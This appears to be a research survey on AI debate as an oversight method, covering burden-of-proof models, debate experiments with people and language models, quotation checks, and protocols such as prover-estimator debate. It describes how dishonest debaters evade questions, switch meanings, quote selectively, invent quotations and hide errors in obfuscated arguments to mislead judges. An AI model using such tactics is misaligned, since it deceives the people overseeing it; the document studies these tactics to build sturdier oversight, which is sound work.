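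Visser, Budzynska and Reed (2017), in *A Critical Discussion Game for Prohibiting Fallacies*, turned a simplified version of the critical discussion into a program that people can play online. Its opening rule stops the protagonist from defending "Britain could disarm" when the standpoint on record is "Britain should disarm". The game also ends as soon as the protagonist retracts the standpoint, so the antagonist cannot treat a failed defence as proof of the opposite. Visser and colleagues regard that move as an implicit shift of the burden of proof.

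Visser and colleagues acknowledge that the program doesn't yet deal with straw men or with evading the burden of proof, because it excludes disputes in which both parties have standpoints. Although its commitment stores are small, the paper describes them inconsistently. Visser and colleagues explain that the standpoint starts only in the protagonist's store, but their printed code puts it in the antagonist's instead. A straw-man test that relied on that code would attribute the standpoint to the wrong player.

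### Settling a tie by the burden of persuasion

Sometimes both debaters have followed the rules and the judge still can't tell whose argument is better. Lawyers settle such cases with the burden of persuasion, the duty to provide an argument that prevails over the counterarguments. They distinguish it from the burden of production, the duty to provide enough evidence to establish a claim if nobody argues against it. In a murder trial, the defendant may have to produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution then has to persuade the court that the killing wasn't self-defence.

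Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, model this with two rounds of labelling. In the first round, an argument is accepted if every argument attacking it is rejected, and rejected if any argument attacking it is accepted. All other arguments are undecided. If several labellings satisfy these conditions, Calegari and Sartor use the one that accepts the fewest arguments.

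The second round revisits only the undecided arguments. An argument whose conclusion carries the burden of persuasion fails if it does not outrank every unrejected counterargument, or if anything it directly rests on is still in doubt. An argument for the opposite conclusion succeeds unless a stronger counterargument has been accepted or one of its direct supports has been rejected.

In Calegari and Sartor's main example, a patient has suffered harm and sues the doctor. The doctor is liable unless she was not negligent, and she was not negligent if she followed the medical guidelines. The evidence about the guidelines conflicts, so after the first round the harm is accepted and everything else is undecided. Under Italian law, as they present it, the doctor has to persuade the court that she was not negligent. The second round therefore rejects her argument and concludes, without any new evidence,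 that she was negligent and liable. If the patient had to prove negligence instead, the same method would clear the doctor.

In the smallest case, a debate has two arguments. Alice argues that step 4 of her proof is valid, Bob argues that it is invalid, and the judge has no reason to prefer either.

| Argument | First round | Second round, burden on Alice | Second round, burden on Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
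| Step 4 is valid | undecided | rejected | accepted |
| Step 4 is invalid | undecided | accepted | rejected |

The burden therefore decides the debate, and the labels "accepted" and "rejected" don't show whether step 4 is valid. Calegari and Sartor's basic method preserves some of that uncertainty, because it can find the doctor negligent while leaving undecided whether she followed the guidelines. An optional further step concludes that she did not. I would leave the question undecided when training AI debaters, because a verdict reached by default is poor evidence about the disputed step.

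The parties can also carry different burdens in the same case. The patient may have to establish liability as a whole, while the doctor has to establish that she was not negligent. Similarly, a protocol could require Alice to establish that her solution is correct and Bob to establish any error he alleges. If the arguments about the alleged error were evenly balanced, Bob's allegation would fail and no longer count against the solution.

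The model doesn't yet include different standards of proof, such as the balance of probabilities or proof beyond reasonable doubt. A protocol would have to specify how convinced the judge must be.

### Language models in a Prakken-style game

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, August 2026) reports on debates run under Prakken's rules. Its platform, Persuasio, lets people and language models argue in ordinary sentences. A language model labels each sentence as one of the six moves, and further prompts update the commitment stores. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. A debate is a draw if it reaches 40 turns without a result. Debates involving a person also end in a draw after 30 minutes.

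The study covered 192 debates about UK government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare: 144 between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. The human debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, all well behind the current frontier. Each model debated in three set-ups: alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also retrieve examples of political arguments.

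Robinson and colleagues ranked the 22 debaters in two ways. First, crowdworkers compared excerpts from the debates and chose the more persuasive speaker, with seven people judging each of 1,386 pairs. The nine model set-ups took the top nine places in this ranking. The second ranking, which the team calls logical persuasiveness, used wins and losses under the rules of the game. A person came first, and people held five of the top ten places in the published table.

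Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically. I don't think the second ranking can support that, because it may reflect stubbornness as much as logic. Each model decided for itself whether it had conceded, and a debater who never conceded or retracted could not lose. The models' instructions also ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. The team warns that some models may be more willing to concede than others.

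They do not report how often debaters made illegal moves or contradicted their own commitments, which would have been the most useful figures for building a checker. The closest evidence is a test of how well the models labelled moves. On 60 hand-labelled sentences, all three models scored a macro-F1 of about 0.60 to 0.62. The main difficulty was telling "why" moves from "question" moves. When the team removed the "why" sentences, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78.

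That confusion would matter a good deal in a test for evasion, because a bare "yes" answers a question, while a "why" move calls for a reason or a retraction. One of Persuasio's labelling instructions classifies sentences containing the word "why" as "why" moves and excludes other questions. "What is your evidence?" might then count only as a question, and a debater could dodge it without breaking a rule. Newer models would probably label the moves better, but an instruction like this could still cause them to mislabel some.

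### How a straw man gets past the record

The tests work on propositions, so a person or program has to decide which proposition each of the debaters' sentences expresses before a checker can apply any rule. Small differences in these interpretations can change who wins.

If a program reads Alice's remark that she has tested every even number up to a thousand as a bare claim, the remark doesn't affect the outcome, and Bob stays ahead. But the program could also read it as "E since T", a second reason for believing her claim. The remark would then answer Bob's original "why E", and Alice would take the lead because nobody has attacked this argument. A game that accepted only deductive proofs would reject it, but Prakken's framework also allows arguments that hold only until somebody gives a reason against them.

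A straw man is especially likely to go undetected in translation because it has to resemble the original claim to work. Persuasio's program checks whether a new statement is "semantically similar" to something already in the speaker's store, and discards it as a duplicate if so. "Divisible by 48 for every even n" and "divisible by 48 for every n" are very similar sentences. A program that treated them as the same would find Bob's version in Alice's store and allow his attack. Worse, it would then count his counterexample as an attack on her argument, and she could not answer it by defending the argument's steps. Robinson and colleagues did not test for this kind of error.

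An exact quotation can still misrepresent an opponent. Walton and Macagno describe a related tactic, wrenching from context, in which the attacker keeps the opponent's words but changes their meaning by altering the context. Attackers can also distort what a speaker only implied, and the hardest cases to identify combine implied commitments with explicit ones.

Even with a perfect translation, the checker still needs a rule for what follows from a store, and classical logic allows too much. Suppose one step of Alice's proof is false, even though her final answer is right. The false step contradicts the accepted axioms of arithmetic, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Bob could then attribute anything he liked to Alice and pass the test.

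Mackenzie's game avoids this by counting only immediate consequences. A party committed to p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" is answerable for q but not yet for r. This is safer but too strict for some honest criticism, since Bob may fairly show that Alice's claim leads to an absurd result after ten steps. He would have to put each step on the record and give her a chance to reject it.

A checker can miss a straw man even when it gets the logic right. In an example that Walton and Macagno take from Lewiński and Oswald, a speaker says that a number of scientific studies, including a recent one, have exposed faults in the government's social policies. The critic mocks the speaker for relying on just one study. A simple test would find nothing wrong, because the speaker's words do imply that one study found faults. But the word "just" distorts the speaker's claim by excluding the other studies.

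A checker therefore needs to identify the kind of attack being made. If Bob shows that Alice's claim implies something false, he has refuted the claim. If he instead objects that her evidence is insufficient, he must consider all the evidence she gave.

Bob could also ask "Do you claim this for every n?" before he attacks. This would use up one of his turns, but it would record Alice's answer in her own words. If she dodged the question, the checker could still flag the unanswered question, which is easier to spot than a distorted paraphrase.

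## Early debate experiments: evasion, cross-examination and checked quotations

When researchers tested debate with people, one of the first problems they found was that debaters left questions unanswered. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people stand in for AI systems that know more than their judge and argue about physics puzzles. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the problems that arose, and the rules they invented in response, in *Writeup* (2020).

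A typical puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after at most ten minutes' reading. Their first debates, in free text, didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

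### How the dishonest debaters got away

The dishonest debater could often ignore a question because the judge lost track of which questions were still open. Pretending not to understand also worked. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then added a new question to take control of the discussion.

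The dialogue games' test for evasion would flag this reply, but it would also flag an honest debater who really was confused.

Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true claims within that framework. Checking individual sentences would not catch this. To counter it, the team had both sides present their own cases at the same time, so that the honest debater wasn't limited to attacking the other side's framework.

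To deal with dodging, the researchers made each debater either concede or challenge every objection. A conceded objection became part of the debater's own argument. One of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round, and this repeated until the debate reached a narrow claim. The judge decided the whole debate on that claim.

A narrow claim and its supporting argument could total at most 250 characters, and claims that short are ambiguous. One dishonest debater took advantage of this by switching between two meanings of "the iceberg" to suit the objection. The debater argued that when air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement doesn't have to, so the water may not spill. If it includes the air, an increase in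 its displacement would make the water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase.

Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. It is a kind of reverse straw man, since the debater misrepresents their own position instead of the opponent's. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too. Honest debaters could try to explain the switch, but this didn't work reliably.

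### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

A debater who waits for the opponent's attack can then choose the most convenient meaning for an earlier claim. The team therefore let the opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know what happened afterwards, so it can't adapt its answer. Each question and each answer is limited to 200 characters. The questioner can ask perhaps ten times, outside the main debate, and show the judge whichever answer helps most.

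The write-up illustrates this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and says that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks the copy what "between" means. If it means greater than 5, only 7 qualifies and the count is wrong. If it includes 5, the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice and the total doesn't follow. If the copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

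A language model is easy to copy by running it again on the transcript up to the relevant point. Human debaters need a workaround. Under one set of rules, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the relevant round, have the opponent settle on an answer, and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

Another version, which the team had not tested, has debaters work in pairs. If Alice suspects Bob of adjusting his answer, Bob's partner, who has been out of the room, reads the debate only up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. Alice wins the debate if the guess is correct. A reader of the write-up objected that a pair with less than an even chance of winning should always use this rule, since a blind guess succeeds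 half the time.

With perfect players, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The dishonest debater in effect commits to an argument far too long to write down, and the honest debater can ask about any part of it.

Evasion remained the weak point, since a copy might answer that the question "is framed in the wrong way". Barnes and colleagues reply that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later, because the opponent can show the judge the evasive answer. A commitment store has the same effect. Still, the team thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule. They also worried that, in training, the rule rewards a debater for being unpredictable to the opponent's copy of the same model while staying consistent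 with its own earlier copies.

Their evidence that cross-examination helped was several practical examples, not a measured success rate. By then they had encountered obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater doesn't know which question to ask.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Later experimenters mostly went back to free text but gave the judge more reliable evidence. Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge had not read. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow. The questions were hard enough that most readers given only 45 seconds with the story got them wrong. In an average debate between humans, the judge saw 3.5 per cent of the story.

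*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used stories from the same collection, but its debater was a small model trained to win. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
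|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | 84 | 74 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | 78 | 80 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 88 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76 | 54 |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | 77 | 68 |

The exception in the second row probably has a lot to do with GPT-4 being bad at deceiving judges. Judges chose the right answer in 87 per cent of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended the wrong one, compared with 60 per cent where a human did.

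Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from the judge hearing both sides, rather than from rebuttal. When the team showed the judge two consultants side by side, arguing for opposite answers without having seen each other's speeches, accuracy was 75 per cent (last row), only two points below debate. Debates with a single round, which left no room for replies, did as well as debates with two. Either the models' rebuttals were poor or the judge made little use of them, so these debates are a weak test of whether an opponent can expose a straw man.

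The fully trained debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than it had before practising against itself, and judge accuracy rose by four points. After training, the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more.

### Why judges still got it wrong

Two of the teams reviewed the sessions in which human judges had chosen the wrong answer. One session could have several faults, so the percentages overlap. In debates, the most common fault was that the honest debater failed to use good evidence from the story. Khan and colleagues found this in 67 per cent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 46 per cent in the earlier human debates. In consultancies, the most common fault was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This occurred in 74 per cent of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study and 52 per cent in the earlier one.

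Both teams also recorded a "lack of clash", meaning that the honest debater hadn't properly answered the opponent. This contributed to 21 per cent of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates and 26 per cent in Khan and colleagues'. These are the closest figures to a rate of evasion in the early experiments, but they are a poor measure of it because they cover only debates that the judge got wrong, about two dozen in the human study, and leave out dodges by the dishonest side.

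Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters than when they simply read a finished debate. Judges might have done better if they could also have made evasive debaters answer, but the experiment didn't test that.

### What a quotation check catches

Khan and colleagues built a simple check for quotations. Debaters mark their quotations with tags, and a program searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quotation verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't.

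Checking quotations deals well with **invented source text**. Without it, a debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell. The team's AI judge became less accurate when they removed the quotations and left only the arguments. It was most accurate with quotations alone, which suggests that the debaters' own prose mostly helped the wrong side. The risk of invention is real, since the critics trained in 2026 began making up quotations.

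With the team's first instructions, however, AI judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The team had to explain the labelling system much more explicitly before the judges marked debaters down for quotations that failed the check.

Checking that quotations are genuine does not prevent **selective quotation**. In one debate from *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the question was why a family was travelling together. One debater said they wanted to colonise new planets and quoted a character called Reba looking forward to a growing community with plenty of babies. The other said they wanted money and quoted Grampa boasting about a hundred million dollars. Each then accused the other of misinterpreting the quotation. Both quotations were genuine, so the check could not settle the dispute. Each debater also asserted that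 the story mentioned no motive of the other kind, which no quotation can verify.

Even a quotation that matches the text word for word can mislead. The program ignores punctuation, so a debater could quote a character's question as a statement and still pass the check. A character's lie or joke could also pass if the debater left out the lines that showed it was one.

An opponent who has read the story is best placed to catch selective quotation. Consultancies have no opponent, so judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment instead asked the consultant to extend particular quotations by line number, or to quote passages from parts of the story that hadn't come up yet, sometimes picked at random. Asking directly for evidence on the other side worked less well, because a dishonest consultant could say there wasn't any.

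**Paraphrase of the opponent** isn't checked, because the program searches the story and not the debate. If Alice says that a character lied once and Bob attacks her for calling the character a habitual liar, the program has no quotation to look up. If Bob instead put Alice's exact words in quotation tags, the program would wrongly mark them as unverified, because they aren't in the story.

Extending the search to the transcript would be easy. OpenAI's rules already had a similar feature. A debater could number any text in the debate and reproduce it later, and the judge could trust that the copy was exact. In the dispute about n³ − 4n, that would stop Bob from leaving the word "even" out of a quotation of Alice's claim, but he could still restate the claim in his own words.

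### When the judge can see the evidence

Debate looks useful in these experiments partly because the judge can't read the story and has little else to go on. Khan and colleagues' AI judge answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly when given the full text, far more than with a debate. Kenton and colleagues found the same in 2024 on three reading tasks, where all four of their judge models did best when they read the article. Debate is therefore better kept for cases where the judge can't read the source.

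Debate may add little when judges can skim the text themselves. In 2022 experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, judges had 90 seconds to look at the story, and debate didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges learned more from skimming the text than from the arguments, though the debates were also much shorter than their own.

On tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues' results varied with the judge. On questions in mathematics, logic and science, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate than when answering alone (p = .037), while for Gemini Pro 1.0 the difference could have been chance (p = .1). When the judge was the same model as the debaters, it did worse after a debate than alone. Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks. All of these judges are now old models, and the human judges in Carro and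 colleagues' 2026 study gained from debates on technical subjects.

A judge can always check for a straw man by scrolling up to read what the opponent said, even if the protocol hides other information. But this helps only if the judge does it. In 38 per cent of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, even though it was on the screen.

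## Who has to prove what in debate protocols

Debates usually end with some claims neither proved nor refuted, and the judge has to decide how to treat them. Counting them as true puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts them, and counting them as false puts it on whoever made them. Every protocol needs a rule for this, though few state one, and in a debate about a long argument the choice can decide who wins.

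### What an unanswered claim is worth

In the debates that Irving and colleagues propose, a claim stands unless the opponent refutes it. In their game for human players, two debaters have seen a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge hasn't. The debaters can say whatever they like, but each may reveal only one pixel to the judge. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, that counts as admitting that she is telling the truth.

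A debater who answers that nobody can tell also has a burden of proof. The judge should reward that answer only if the debater wins the argument that ignorance is justified, because otherwise it would be a safe answer to every question.

Letting unrefuted claims stand saves the judge a lot of work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures that work as the number of transcript bits the judge must inspect, and concludes that even complex tasks may need very little human judgement.

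But a claim can go unrefuted because the critic was careless or never had a turn. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates their judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could rebut anything. They describe a more cautious rule, under which judges who can't rely on the debaters' skill decide a debate only when one side has given positive proof. They concede that this sacrifices some of the power of the original proposal, but expect that as debaters improve, judges will be able to treat a missing refutation as proof again.

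### A hundred steps and one error

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold for her conclusion to follow. One step is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but all the steps look equally plausible and neither debater knows which one is wrong. The judge has time to check only one step.

If unrefuted claims stand, Bob must name the faulty step. He can only guess which of the 100 it is, so Alice wins 99 debates out of 100. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half, as Alice and Bob did when they counted primes, doesn't help him. Seven splits take them from 100 steps to one, but Bob has to guess each time which half contains the error, so he is no more likely to find it. To catch the error nine times in ten, the judge would have to check 90 steps.

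If the judge rejects unproved claims, a dishonest Alice loses because the judge has seen only one of her steps confirmed, but an honest Alice with 100 sound steps loses for the same reason.

Assigning probabilities to the steps doesn't help the judge either. A judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of about 100 steps, and treats them as independent, should be about 37 per cent sure that all of them hold, whether the argument is sound or flawed.

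Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They ran into it in debates about physics puzzles, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every puzzle they were studying. The judge sees a complicated argument. One debater says a flaw is unlikely enough that the judge can trust the argument, and the other disagrees. Any step the judge checks is right if the argument is honest, and almost always right if it is dishonest.

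### How to hide an error from yourself

Alice doesn't need to know where the error is to build an argument like this. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Let F be the false statement she has to defend. She picks a statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, as far as anyone can tell, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which.

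She then defends "A" with another coin-flip statement, B. Her two new claims are "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". She defends "if A, then F" in the same way with a third statement. That makes four claims, again with exactly one false. Each round doubles the number of claims, so after seven rounds she has 128, and only one is false.

In a more familiar example, Alice and Bob debate whether a very large number has any prime factors other than itself. Bob runs a standard test, which shows that such factors exist but doesn't find them. Alice claims that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. One of her claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number, and widely used encryption relies on that being infeasible. When he says that one of her claims must be wrong, she can reply that there must be a wrong step in his proof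 that the test works.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work. Bob could persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of the number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would be good evidence that there isn't one, while Bob's failure to find a factor would prove little. Whether a critic's failure to find a flaw should count against them therefore depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed.

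It is often hard to prove that an argument is flawed. An expert who has seen many similar physics problems may distrust a way of approaching one without being able to justify the suspicion to a layperson. Mathematicians have also believed faulty proofs for years.

It is less clear how often trained models would argue like this. Barnes and Christiano's examples came from people looking for weaknesses in debate. Michael and colleagues found no significant problem with obfuscated arguments in their debates about stories, but the debaters in that study could settle many points by quoting the text, which isn't possible for a long chain of reasoning.

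Barnes and Christiano had already changed the scoring to allow for uncertainty. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, an honest debater says so, and a dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge picks the closer estimate once the truth is known, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. They therefore scored the stated probabilities with a rule under which honest estimates do best on average. They also deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing which claim to examine next, so that nobody could keep asking the same question without penalty. Neither change solved the obfuscation problem, because an honest critic who thinks each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong still can't show the judge which step is wrong.

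Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works before Bob said anything. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power, but the protocol loses the main attraction of debate, which was the need to examine only a small part of a long argument.

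### Making the proposer find the critic's mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the argument short by changing who has to find a mistake. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her answer into a few subclaims.
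3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. He can also state how they depend on one another, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
4. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim, until what is left is simple enough for the judge to decide.

Alice earns points when Bob's probability for a claim doesn't fit the probabilities he gives its subclaims, if she predicted the direction of his error. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She also receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more probable Bob considers her answer. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice can recover early losses once the judge gives a verdict.

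Bob can respond to the flawed 100-step argument by saying that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 1 per cent chance of being false. These probabilities are consistent because they give the conclusion no chance of being true. Alice picks a step and says that he has underestimated its chance of being true. She is probably right, but Bob had put that chance at 99 per cent, so she is rewarded for correcting an error of only one percentage point. If she hides the flaw among another 100 steps in the next round, his error shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point. Hiding the flaw no longer helps her, because Bob wins if neither of them can find it.

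A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. If all 100 steps hold and he insists that one is false without saying which, he is wrong about the conclusion, but the 99% confidence this implies in each step is only one percentage point too low.

The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her argument to be stable. Suppose the probability of an error in each subclaim is at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that these errors change the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. When all 100 steps must hold, a 1 per cent chance of error in each can overturn the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 100. Suppose instead the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn this claim, so ρ is only 4.

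If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected payoff over d rounds is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she sometimes answers wrongly, Bob has a strategy that holds her average payoff to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she gets right, so she does best by being right more often. But the payoff at stake is small. With three rounds, it is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and one in a hundred million when ρ = 100.

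For a fixed, small ρ, an honest Alice with only a 100-step proof will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe error, since the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. They suggest having debaters supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and reserving prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This division seems sensible because a proof checker is as reliable on long proofs as on short ones.

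The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so she may still get away with some wrong answers. Bob's winning strategy depends on hers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for every update to her. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

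Their proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate would be useful, so training would have to find him some other way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a similar argument for putting learning at the centre of the theory, since an answer that debaters could certify in principle is of little use if training never produces debaters who can certify it.

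### Losing because the argument is fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from 2026, offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Before the debate, everyone agrees how subclaims combine into a conclusion, for example that all of them must hold or that a majority must. Then:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her answers don't add up to the claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
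3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the result exceeds an agreed limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
5. After d rounds, the judge decides the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

The measure in step 3 is called fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the stability parameter ρ. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. If an argument has 100 steps and all of them must hold, an error in any one could change the conclusion, so each step needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 100. If a claim requires a majority and 66 of 99 papers support it, 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it.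 Each supporting paper then needs a weight of only 1/17, and ρ is about 3.9.

Bob can use the same weights to choose which subclaim to examine. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. If Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to its weight, he therefore picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, his chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ^d.

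With ρ = 4 and three rounds, each debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 150 debates would catch it nine times in ten, whereas checking every final subclaim in a tree with 99 branches at each split would take 970,299 checks. If Alice is right, has a suitable argument and plays honestly, she never loses, so a single loss shows that at least one of these conditions fails.

Bob needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaim is false. This improves on the original debate, where he had to point to the lie. The guarantees also hold for each question, and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's.

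No protocol that treats the judge as a black box, asking questions and seeing only the answers, can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions differ, a checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions to be right at least 90 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. That comes to 52 questions in the three-round example and 80 for the 100-step argument. Rearranging the 100 steps into pairs doesn't avoid the limit, because each pair has a sensitivity of 2, which multiplies to 128 over seven layers.

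The honest 100-step argument also loses under the new protocol. If the limit is 10, for example, Bob calculates a sensitivity of 100 and Alice loses, although nobody has found an error. She would also lose if she relied on 50 of 99 papers, since one bad paper would reverse the majority. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends this as a natural restriction when each step rests on fuzzy human judgement. It is harder to defend for a mathematical proof, which can be long and still correct. Either way, a loss at step 3 is evidence that the argument is fragile, not that the answer is false, so a record of verdicts should list these losses separately from answers shown to be false.

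### When "incorrect" becomes a claim of its own

A dispute is mixed when the two sides defend opposed answers, and non-mixed when one side only doubts the other's answer. The protocols also differ in how much a critic must commit to before the critic can win by raising a doubt.

| Format | What the critic is committed to | If neither side finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed answers | A rival answer | The judge compares two incomplete cases |
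| Recursive debate, as in the prime-counting example | The claim that a particular part is false | The proposer usually wins |
| Prover-estimator debate | A consistent set of probabilities | The critic wins |
| Fractional block sensitivity debate | Nothing, unless the critic objects that the argument is too sensitive | The proposer wins that run, but may lose a later one |

In consultancy, the work of drawing out evidence against the consultant falls on the judge.

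A critic who says "incorrect" must prove it but does not have to locate the error. In the example about prime factors, Bob could prove that Alice's conclusion was false without knowing which of her two claims had failed. But if he says that step 4 is wrong, he is making a narrower claim, which he cannot establish by proving that the conclusion is false.

Bob may be unable to find a faulty step or offer a counterproof. Under most rules, he must then either assert an error he can't show or say nothing. Prover-estimator debate lets him state a probability instead and penalizes him in proportion to how far off it is. Without some penalty like this, a critic who can win by doubting has a strong incentive to demand proof of everything.

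Bob can still change his account of what he meant. If a protocol lets him write "incorrect" in free text, it should make him state whether he is rejecting the conclusion, rejecting a step or expressing doubt, because each calls for a different defence.

### A perfect judge and claims that never change

The theorems about both new protocols treat the judge as an oracle, which answers any question correctly in a single step. Human judges make mistakes, and even rare ones can matter a great deal in the sensitivity protocol. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 2 per cent of true final claims. Over 150 independent debates, an honest Alice would have about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least once, so a single loss would no longer show that she was dishonest. The judge would have to compare how often she lost with how often a dishonest Alice would be expected to lose. With ρ = 4 and three rounds,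 that could mean distinguishing three losses from about five.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* handles this more realistically in a setting with one model and a human verifier. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both error rates must be supplied for each application.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect the judge's random errors to cancel out during training, but not systematic errors, such as those that occur when some claims reliably exploit a human bias. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of their safety case to secure.

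The theorems also assume that a claim stays the same from one round to the next. Bob supplies only probabilities in prover-estimator debate, and in the sensitivity protocol he either objects or picks a subclaim. The protocol then carries Alice's subclaim into the next round exactly as she wrote it, so Bob can't restate it. The theorems therefore don't show that a straw man would lose, because the protocols' rules don't allow one.

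In a debate written in ordinary prose, Bob can drop the word "even" from Alice's claim about n³ − 4n and attack the altered claim. The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on her being able to defend every claim in her own argument. Bob's version isn't part of that argument, so she may be unable to defend it, and the judge may count that against her.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debates in which debaters take turns revealing facts about the world and the judge can test one of those facts. It considers only truthful statements, because lying doesn't help a debater if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and punish it. Kovařík and Carey prove that such debates reach the truth when the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds. Their reason for excluding lies would also apply to misquoting an opponent,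 but only if the judge checks the transcript.

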